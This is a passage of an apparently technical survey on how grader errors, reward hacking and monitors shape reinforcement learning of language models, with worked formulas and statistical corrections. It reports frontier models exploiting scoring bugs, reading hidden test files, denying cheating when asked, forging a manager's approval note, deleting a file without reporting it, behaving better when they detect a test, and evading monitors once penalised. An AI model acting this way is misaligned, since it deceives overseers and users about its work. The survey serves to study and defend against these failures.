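$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[u] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[v] \le d$$

The usual method turns this into a single objective with a multiplier *λ* that cannot be negative:

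$$L(\theta, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[u] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[v] - d)$$

Training changes the weights to increase *L*. After each batch of attempts, it also updates the multiplier, where *v̄* is the average number of detected violations in the batch and *η* is a small step size:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{v} - d)\big)$$

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the multiplier rises while violations exceed the cap and falls once they are below it. Developers therefore choose an acceptable rate of violations instead of guessing a penalty. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have used the method to train language models to be helpful while keeping a measure of harmfulness below a threshold.

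Suppose the cap in the earlier example is 0.05 detected violations per attempt. If the model breaks the rule in a share *s* of its attempts, its success rate is 0.6 + 0.4*s*, and the grader detects 0.5*s* violations per attempt. The success rate within the cap is highest at *s* = 0.1. The model then breaks the rule in 10% of attempts, twice the cap, because the grader misses half of the violations. The multiplier should settle around 0.8, where obeying and breaking the rule give the same expected reward.

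*SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, adapts the method to GRPO. It calculates separate advantages for the reward and for violations, then combines them. For the group of four above, subtracting the violation advantage from the reward advantage with a multiplier of 1 gives +1.58 for the obedient success, −0.42 for each failure and −0.73 for the violation. This order is sensible, but a large enough multiplier would again push the model toward the obedient failures.

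A cap on the average does not suit rules that a model must never break. For a related reason, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety out of the overall reliability score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and treat safety violations as hard constraints. A model that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% can still have an excellent average.

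The third option is a hard gate, which gives a reward only if the attempt succeeds and the grader detects no violation. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* uses this condition to select attempts for fine-tuning a model. In the example, obeying earns 0.6 and violating earns 0.5. But the gate has no effect on violations that the grader misses. If the grader detected 30% of violations instead of half, violating would earn 0.7, again more than obeying.

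A gate also depends on how success is defined. Suppose the right response is to refuse, but the grader counts only completed requests as successes. A model that obeys the rule then earns 0, while one that breaks it earns 0.5. A fixed penalty would have to exceed 2 for refusing to earn the higher reward. It is better to count a correct refusal as a success, as tau2-bench does, so that the model is also rewarded for obeying the rule.

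For tasks where almost no attempt passes the gate, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends first fine-tuning the model on examples, adding partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

### Rules that a program can check

All three methods need a grader that can detect violations. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes objective rules, which a program can verify, from subjective ones, which require interpretation. Its example of an objective rule is a ban on sending money to a particular account, whereas a ban on sending money to people the user dislikes is subjective.

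Whether a program can check a rule also depends on what the records contain:

| Rule | What a program would need |
|---|---|
| Cancel only within 24 hours of booking | The booking time and the current time |
| Look up a reservation before changing it | A log of the model's tool calls, in order |
| Get the customer's consent before charging them | A record of the consent and exactly what it covered |
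| Refund a customer at most $100 a month | Every refund to that customer, including those from other conversations |
| Waive the fee only in exceptional cases | A definition of "exceptional", which the rule does not give |

The consent rule is a common problem for programs that check logs, because customers usually give consent in ordinary conversation. Hua and colleagues tested such programs on two small models' runs from tau3-bench, the successor to tau2-bench. From ordinary logs, the programs detected a violation in 16% of one model's runs that contained one and 19% of the other's. The researchers then gave the models a tool that recorded the customer's permission as structured data. Detection rose to 63% and 58%, with only one false alarm in 53 runs without violations. Language models supplied most of the labels, but they agreed with people on 27 of 30 runs. Developers can make many more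 violations detectable by changing what their systems record, although these programs still missed about 40% of the runs with violations.

Checking one action at a time can miss violations. Under the refund rule, three refunds of $40 each stay under the limit individually but exceed it together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes several failures of this kind, in which every step passes its check but the whole workflow breaks the rules. In other cases, whether an action breaks a rule depends on facts the model cannot see, such as another department's records. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) finds that models cannot reliably recognize these cases without the missing facts. Penalizing a model for such a violation would teach it little unless it could look up the relevant fact.

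Short programs can enforce rules well when the facts they need are available. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put four such programs between GPT-4o mini and the tau2-bench airline database. Each could block a change that broke a particular rule and return the reason to the model. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Nearly all the gain came from the program that checked whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation, which was right all 161 times it blocked a change. Another program was right only 5% of the times it blocked one. If developers used that program to assign penalties in training, they would mostly punish the model for permitted actions.

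Im tried language models for the same job and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In one case, the checking model repeatedly rejected a valid request because it could not confirm the order's status. The software had given it only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status began at character 950.

### Rules that need judgment

Even rules that look precise can have several reasonable readings. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found 17 such ambiguities in the airline and retail rules of tau2-bench. For example, the airline forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets but lets every customer upgrade their cabin. The rules do not settle whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. tau3-bench later revised two tasks that depend on this question, and the expected answers now permit the workaround in one and refuse it in the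 other.

Seven of the 50 airline tasks involved gaps in the rules that affected how models behaved. GPT-5's success rate was 32.1% on these tasks and 64.5% on the others. On one task, three models failed all 12 attempts because they read a rule on compensation more strictly than the answer key did. A reward based on that key would train the model to guess which reading the designer had in mind. Cao recommends clarifying the rule, or accepting several outcomes when it is ambiguous. The two gaps in the retail rules caused no trouble because the shop's tools reject the actions in question.

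People also find it hard to judge whether a model followed the rules. The two people in Im's study at first agreed on this for 65% of the runs, and for 74% after they settled on a clearer criterion. None of Im's automatic graders matched the two people's final labels better than calling every run compliant would have.

A rule that allows something "only in exceptional cases" is harder still to check, because the company has deliberately left the decision to someone's judgment. Developers could replace the phrase with a list of exceptions, such as a death in the family or a cancelled flight. A program could then check the rule, but it would reject unforeseen cases that the company would have wanted to allow. Developers could instead have a model grader decide, and accept errors like those in Im's study.

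Another option is to turn the judgment into a step that leaves a record. The rule could require a supervisor to approve each exception, and a program could check that the approval came before the refund. The program could not determine whether the case was exceptional, but it could establish that someone with authority had decided it was. This works only if the model cannot create the approval itself. In one *Unfinished-Bench* run, a financial return still needed the chief financial officer's signature. Muse Glimmer 30B added a note falsely saying that the officer had approved it by email, and submitted the return.

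## How grading errors affect training

How much a grading error harms training depends mainly on whether the model can learn to cause it. Random errors mostly slow training, but errors that follow a pattern can teach the model to produce wrong outputs, even if those errors are rare at first.

### Random errors

Suppose the chance of a grading error depends only on whether the output is correct. Let *r*<sup>∗</sup> be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and let *r̃* be the score the grader gives. If *ρ*<sup>+</sup> is the false positive rate and *ρ*<sup>−</sup> is the false negative rate, a wrong output earns *ρ*<sup>+</sup> on average and a correct one earns 1 − *ρ*<sup>−</sup>. One formula covers both cases:

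$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes the constant *ρ*<sup>+</sup>. The useful part of the signal is true correctness multiplied by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. For example, if a grader accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 7% of correct ones, wrong outputs average 0.10 and correct ones 0.93. The difference is 0.83, which is *J*. A perfect grader would give a difference of 1, so the errors weaken the signal by 17%.

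GRPO also divides by the standard deviation *σ* of the scores, so grading errors weaken the training signal more on hard tasks. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct outputs exceeds that of wrong ones by *J*/*σ*. If the model is right half the time, *σ* is about 0.5 with or without the errors, and the gap shrinks by 17%. If it is right one time in ten, the errors raise *σ* from 0.30 to about 0.39, and the gap shrinks by about 36%.

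Rad and colleagues then work out how the probability *p* of a wrong output changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here *η* sets the size of each update. The sign of *J* determines the direction:

- **Positive.** The model's error rate falls toward zero, and grading errors only delay this. With *J* = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.
- **Zero.** The grader accepts wrong outputs as often as correct ones, so training has no consistent direction.
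- **Negative.** The grader accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones, and accuracy falls toward zero. Gupta and Joshi describe what looks like a case of this, in which training on rubrics with negated criteria lowered a score from 23.4 to 2.9.

The formula also implies that learning cannot start if the model never produces a correct output, because *p* is then 1 and nothing changes. False negatives slow training especially in its late stages. Once the error rate is small, cutting it tenfold multiplies the total training time by about three without false negatives and by about ten with them.

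### How well the theory fits

Some experiments match these predictions closely. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, so that *J* was only 0.2. The model still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while it reached 76% without the errors. When they reversed half of the rewards, which makes *J* zero, the model failed to learn.

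Another model in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. A model's starting abilities therefore matter in ways that *J* does not capture.

The distribution of errors also matters. In a separate study, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, but reversing those of 10% of individual attempts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Real training runs stop after a fixed budget, so errors that slow learning can also lower final performance. When Rad and colleagues trained a model to write code with *J* = 0.3, it reached about 15% or 16% accuracy, compared with 21% without errors. The run with more false positives did slightly worse than the run with more false negatives, although *J* is the main factor in the theory.

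Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, even though they carry no information about which answers are right. Other model families gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi describe several competing explanations. One is that the test problems were already in the model's training data, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from the first 60% of each. If a benchmark is older than the model, a rising score on it is therefore weak evidence that the grader is sound.

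### Errors the model can learn to trigger

The 10% and 7% in the example are close to the error rates that Gupta and Joshi give for the weak medical grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments. As training went on, a growing share of the new credit this grader gave was wrong, whereas the theory, with *J* at 0.83, would predict only a modest delay.

The theory fails here because it assumes that all wrong outputs are equally likely to pass. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are correct, and another 2% are wrong but contain a phrase that the grader always accepts. If the grader makes no other errors, its false positive rate is 2.5% (2 of every 80 wrong outputs) and *J* is 0.975, close to a perfect score of 1. But an output with the phrase gets the same reward as a correct one, so training makes both more likely. If the same number of errors were spread randomly across all wrong outputs,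 each kind of wrong output would pass only one time in 40, and training would make them all less likely.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding known errors to an accurate grader. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the accurate grader. The added errors had very different effects:

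| Error added to the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives at moderate rates | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts any answer within a set distance of the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | Collapse |

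Gupta and Joshi report accuracy after training of 85.6% with the accurate grader, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error, and 0.6% with the "python" error.

"Certainly" and "python" led to different results because the models tended to write different things after each word. A model that starts with "Certainly" can still do the arithmetic properly. Models that wrote "python" went on to produce something like a program and, because they couldn't run it, made up its output. Training reinforced the made-up answers and pushed the model away from working through the sum. Once nearly every output contains the trigger word, every attempt gets the same score and the model stops learning.

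Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,A^*(y) \mid y \text{ contains } t\,\right]$$

Here *A*<sup>∗</sup>(*y*) is the advantage output *y* would get from a perfect grader, and *C*(*t*) is its average over the outputs that contain the trigger. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are better than average. When they repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases, common triggers with a positive value usually led to a plateau, and rare ones could also spread and cause a plateau. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse. Rare ones tended to die out, probably because correct answers became common before the model had produced the trigger often enough to reinforce it.

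Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse completely even when the initial false positive rate was very low. In another test, they halved the range of wrong answers that the grader accepted, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial error rate but made the final result worse, probably because training consistently pushed the model toward errors on that side.

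False negatives were much less harmful than false positives, because a model gains reward by avoiding them. When the grader rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

### Where this happens without planted errors

Real graders have exploitable errors too. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model grader that tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase for introducing reasoning. During training, 94% of the model's outputs turned into such a phrase. In another experiment, five of ten training runs against a model grader collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit nothing.

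A model that can edit its own tests may need several tries to find a way to cheat. In one study, the model's early efforts to cheat failed and it gave up on them, but it later succeeded and ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts. Earlier training also matters. After researchers fine-tuned six models on example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating, two began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true accuracy collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their accuracy stopped rising but did not collapse.

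Many graders with false positives do not cause this problem. One study trained a model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems whose tests miss some wrong programs. The flawed tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20. False positives did not become more common over 800 training steps, probably because each gap was specific to one problem's tests, so exploiting it taught the model nothing it could use on other problems. This is reassuring about ordinary gaps in test suites, but less so for long tasks in which one trick, such as tampering with the scoring program, works everywhere.

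Wrong reference answers fall somewhere in between. When researchers replaced correct references with a model's own typical mistakes, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the references wrong, and the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. The model had no control over which questions had wrong references, but training still reinforced mistakes it already tended to make. Developers who use one model to write reference answers for a similar one run this risk.

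### Why a grader's accuracy changes

A false positive rate is an average over different kinds of wrong output. Let *s<sub>k</sub>* be the share of wrong outputs that are of kind *k*, and let *a<sub>k</sub>* be the chance that the grader accepts that kind. Then

$$\rho^+ = \sum_k s_k\, a_k$$

Training favors the kinds of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, so their shares grow and the false positive rate *ρ*<sup>+</sup> rises even though the grader stays the same. In the earlier example, outputs with the accepted phrase made up 2.5% of the wrong outputs. If training raises that share to half, the false positive rate becomes 50%. When Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept near misses, its false positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50.

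The grader can also become less accurate because the model improves and its mistakes become harder to spot.

A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs only roughly predicts how well it will work in training. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison in which graders with 81% accuracy or less left the model worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. In another case, however, replacing a rule-based answer checker with a far more accurate one raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the training reward. They also caution that nobody has directly measured how far tests on fixed outputs understate the problem for natural graders in reinforcement learning.

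### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

Developers often penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the model gives high probability to outputs that the starting model would rarely produce. If *π*<sub>0</sub> is the starting model and *π* is the model in training, the aim becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

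where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the best solution for a given task is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

When training penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point and the grader is pass-or-fail, the optimum raises the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, whether the output is correct or a false positive. The ratio of correct outputs to false positives therefore stays as it was in the starting model. If the starting model produced 20% correct outputs and 2% that fool the grader, about one accepted output in 11 would be wrong at the optimum. Without the penalty, a model that only fools the grader earns as much reward as one that is always correct, so the penalty offers real protection here.

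The penalty helps much less on hard tasks. If 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's outputs is correct and 1 in 50 is wrong but accepted by the grader, the optimum contains 20 accepted wrong outputs for every correct one. The penalty favors whatever rewarded behavior is already common, and on a long task that is often something easier than doing the work.

The penalty also makes random errors more harmful. They reduce the factor that favors correct outputs from *e*<sup>1/*β*</sup> to *e*<sup>*J*/*β*</sup>. With *β* = 0.25 and a model that starts at 20% accuracy, the optimal policy is about 93% accurate with a perfect grader but only 65% accurate with *J* = 0.5. Longer training does not close this gap. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about GRPO with a KL penalty, and they cite a study in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study combined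 a KL penalty with a fixed budget and left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of updates, so the penalty explains only part of the drop.

Training against a learned reward model can keep raising the score while true quality falls. This problem, called overoptimization, predates verifiable rewards, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived scaling laws for it in 2023. Programmatic checks are susceptible to it too when a model can learn to trigger their errors.

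### Cheating by current models

Models can learn to exploit a grader only if some of their attempts find a way to do it, and current models are good at finding one. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the same models correctly answered that this was not what users wanted. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

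Cheating rates depend heavily on how the test is set up. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) placed each task's reference solution and tests in a folder that the model could open, and used software to record whether it did. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol read the files in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 15.9% but raised Gemini's to 59.8%. The software detects only this method, so these rates leave out any other cheating. But a note in the folder described the files without forbidding anyone to read them, so some of the recorded runs without a warning may not count as cheating. Claude Opus 5, for example, read a test file and said so in its report.

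Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated 78% to 100% of the time on one, where passing the tests required violating the task description, and at most 2% of the time on the other. A model's "reward hacking rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark produced it.

In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published a broader comparison. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran each model five times on 25 scenarios, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, a model asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The table combines results from the tracker with others that appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

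| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

News coverage, including Cawley's article, treated these results as a sign of progress. The table compares models with one another, not one developer's models over time, but other evidence also points to progress. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark, and the next best model, Opus 5.5, in about 30%.

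Part of the improvement may be that models recognize tests. Adding a line to tell Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut its cheating rate on one task from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, from 57% to 53%. These results, which peralice calls very tentative, cover only one unusual task. But if they hold up, low rates in tests may understate how often a model cheats elsewhere. Some of the cheating was also easy to miss. At first peralice mistook several flagged runs for grader errors, and only later noticed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

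Cheating can also spread between models that work together, as they do on many long projects. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work which passed the visible tests would count. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. That share fell to 34% when an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat. Training on such group work could reinforce a trick that one agent found by chance.

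Anthropic says that reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder to reduce as models advance. The newest models' low rates of reward hacking show that developers can still make progress, at least on the kinds of cheating that the tests cover.

### Better graders and trusted checks

A stronger grader helps, but often by less than its accuracy suggests. Gupta and Joshi report that adding a model grader to a rule-based one raised scores by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. A version that called a small model only when the rules rejected an answer raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and time per step by 6%. These were answer-checking tasks, where most errors are false negatives.

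Developers can also retrain a grader on the tricks that fool it. In one experiment, this cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original grader. A new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained graders 9% to 31% of the time. If developers know the grader's error rates, they can instead adjust the training updates to account for them. This method assumes that the errors are random, and nobody has tested it against errors that the model can trigger.

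Occasional checks by a trusted grader can limit the damage from a faulty one. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect grader on one step in 10 meant that training that would have plateaued was only delayed, while stopping collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct work. The faulty grader then gave every attempt the same score, which provided no training signal, so in effect the model learned only from the trusted steps. For open-ended tasks, a trusted grader is hard to find, and paying expert reviewers to grade even a tenth of the steps could be very expensive.

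When grading errors come from software that a model can tamper with, developers can repair the software. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 frontier models on multistep tasks that offer shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or changing the function that scores the work. Gupta and Joshi report that securing the graders of such tasks cut the rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate.

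In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automate such repairs. One AI agent looks for ways to cheat, another patches the grader, and software checks that known legitimate solutions still pass. They used a fairly weak model for both agents, then had Claude Opus 5 attack the patched graders on 102 tasks. The patches reduced its success rate at cheating from 69.9% to 12.1%, but only from 99.3% to 63.1% when it could read the grader's code. Honest attempts succeeded about as often as before. These were deliberate attacks by a model that had already been trained, so they don't show what a model would discover over thousands of training steps.

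### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Penalizing detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. GRAFT, a method that Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, published in October, avoids this by using the monitor to decide where in the model learning takes place:

1. Developers add two sets of new neurons to the model, called "retain" and "forget", and freeze the original weights.
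2. The model makes its attempts with both sets switched on, and the monitor's verdict does not change the reward.
3. If the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the forget neurons. Otherwise it updates both sets.
4. After training, developers remove the forget neurons.

The model still earns reward for a cheat that the monitor flags, so it gains nothing by switching to a cheat that the monitor cannot detect. Developers typically also train the retain neurons alone, on separate tasks where cheating is impossible, so that the model works well after the forget neurons are removed.

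The main test used an arithmetic puzzle in which Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, had to write both a solution and the code that tested it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing a rule from the test, or changing the puzzle. The monitor detected only replaced tests. When detected cheating was penalized, the model stopped replacing tests but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the cheating had stopped. With GRAFT, all three kinds of cheating fell to nearly zero after the forget neurons were removed, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. This drop in cheating depended on separating the updates to the two sets of neurons. When Ward and colleagues updated both sets on every attempt, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

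The GRAFT experiments used tasks and monitors for which penalties were known to fail, so the results do not show how often GRAFT would be needed. The monitors were simple programs rather than language models, and the reinforcement learning used only tasks with a single response. GRAFT often did worse than a penalty on the intended task, since removing the forget neurons can also remove useful skills. It can also fail to remove cheating if what those neurons learn from detected cheats does not carry over to undetected ones.

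### Evidence from long tasks

In their October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verification for long agent tasks. The evidence on those tasks came from audits of graders. Nearly all the studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of their tasks were mathematical.

In one experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on recordings of other models doing coding tasks with many steps. Half of the recordings contained cheating. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained only on the honest recordings cheated about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, models trained with most methods cheated less than about 5% of the time, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run. The recordings were also fixed in advance, so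 the model could not search for a grader's mistakes as it could in reinforcement learning.

Developers who train models on long tasks therefore have little published evidence for predicting how their grader's errors will change. They can measure those errors as training proceeds by comparing the grader's verdicts with trusted judgments on a sample of the model's latest outputs.

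## Estimating the rate of correct outputs from imperfect grades

A grader's pass rate is usually a biased estimate of the share of outputs that are correct. Developers can correct the bias by using a sample of outputs with trusted labels to estimate how often the grader errs. The corrected figure is an average, so it does not show whether any single output is correct. It can also become wrong if the model trains further against the same grader.

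### Correcting a pass rate

Two rates describe a pass-or-fail grader:

- sensitivity = P(grader accepts | output is correct)
- specificity = P(grader rejects | output is wrong)

Sensitivity is one minus the false negative rate, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate. Let *θ* be the true share of correct outputs and *p* the share that the grader accepts. The accepted outputs include most of the correct ones and some of the wrong ones:

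$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The denominator is Youden's index, *J*, which also determines how much random errors slow training. The formula dates from 1978, and statisticians have long used it for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model graders.

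Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 accepts 80% of a model's outputs. The true success rate is 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. Out of 100 outputs, the grader accepts about 73 of the 77 correct ones and 7 of the 23 wrong ones. If the specificity has fallen to 0.50, the same pass rate means a success rate of 0.30 / 0.45, or about 67%.

The raw pass rate is close to the true rate of correct outputs here because the two kinds of grading error nearly cancel, but they would not cancel for a weaker model. If only 20% of its outputs were correct, the same grader (with a specificity of 0.70) would accept 43%. The pass rate would also understate progress, because a true gain of 10 percentage points raises it by only 6.5.

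### What the labeled sample costs

Nobody knows the two rates exactly. Developers estimate them by having people label a sample of outputs and comparing the labels with the grader's verdicts. The correct outputs in the sample give the sensitivity, and the wrong ones give the specificity. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty from this sample with that of the pass rate. The approximate variance of the corrected estimate is

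$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where *q*<sub>1</sub> is the sensitivity, *q*<sub>0</sub> is the specificity, *n* is the number of outputs that only the grader has scored, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of labeled outputs that are correct and wrong.

In the example, suppose the grader scored 10,000 outputs and people labeled 100 correct ones and 100 wrong ones. The last row of the table ignores the grader and uses only people's verdicts on 200 randomly chosen outputs:

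| Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 79% to 81% |
| Corrected rate, if the grader's error rates were known exactly | 76% to 78% |
| Corrected rate, with error rates from the labeled sample | 71% to 84% |
| People's verdicts alone | 71% to 83% |

The interval for the raw pass rate is narrow but misses the true value. The corrected interval is much wider, and nearly all of its width comes from the labeled sample, so running the grader on another million outputs would hardly narrow it. The people's verdicts alone give a slightly better estimate, even though the comparison favors the grader, since people would have to check about 430 random outputs to find 100 wrong ones.

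A grader therefore has to be quite accurate before it improves on the labels used to calibrate it. Lee and colleagues show that if its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favorable case, where half of the outputs are correct. They tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better, and none met this condition. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

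The correction is more useful when developers can reuse the labels. Suppose the same grader scores a new batch of harder tasks on which only 40% of outputs are correct. It accepts 56%, and the formula recovers the 40%. Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains valid when the success rate changes, provided the grader's two error rates stay the same. A popular alternative, prediction-powered inference, measures how much the grader overstates the success rate on the labeled outputs and subtracts that amount. It often gives narrower intervals, but the grader overstated the rate by about 3 points on the first batch and overstates it by 16 on the second. Subtracting the first batch's 3 points would put the second batch's success rate at 53%.

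### Testing whether a model is good enough

Developers sometimes need to make a decision rather than an estimate, such as whether a model fails rarely enough to release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a statistical test for such decisions. The test assumes that the model's failure rate is at or above a chosen limit, and certifies the model only if the grader's verdicts would be very unlikely under that assumption.

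Suppose the limit is 25%. At exactly that failure rate, the grader in the example would reject 70% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones, for a total of

$$0.70 \times 0.25 + 0.05 \times 0.75 = 0.2125$$

A rejection rate below 21.25% therefore suggests that the model is good enough. But the sample may have been lucky, and the grader's error rates are only estimates. The test allows for this by lowering the cutoff:

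$$c = r - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \alpha^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

Here *α* is the 25% limit, *r* is 21.25%, and 1.645 gives a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. With the same samples as before, the cutoff is 17.9%. The grader rejected 20% of the outputs, so the test does not certify the model, even though its estimated failure rate of 23% is under the limit. To pass, a model would need an estimated failure rate below about 20%. If developers knew the grader's error rates exactly, the cutoff would be 20.6% and this model would pass.

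Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic-comment, hate-speech and chatbot-safety data, and the rate of wrong certifications stayed at about the intended 5%. With accurate graders, the method certified good models more often than a test that used only the human labels, but prediction-powered methods usually did better still. The 5% is approximate because the error bound in their proof includes a term that shrinks only as the samples grow. They warn that the method may be imprecise when failures are rare or the labeled sample is tiny.

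### How far to trust one accepted output

A user who receives one output needs to know how likely that output is to be correct, given that the grader accepted it. This probability is the grader's precision:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\theta \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

A grader's precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, depends on how often the model succeeds as well as on the grader's error rates. Suppose a grader has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 7%, and the model gets a hard task right in 5% of attempts. Only about a third of the accepted outputs are correct. If the model were right 77% of the time, the same grader's precision would be about 97%.

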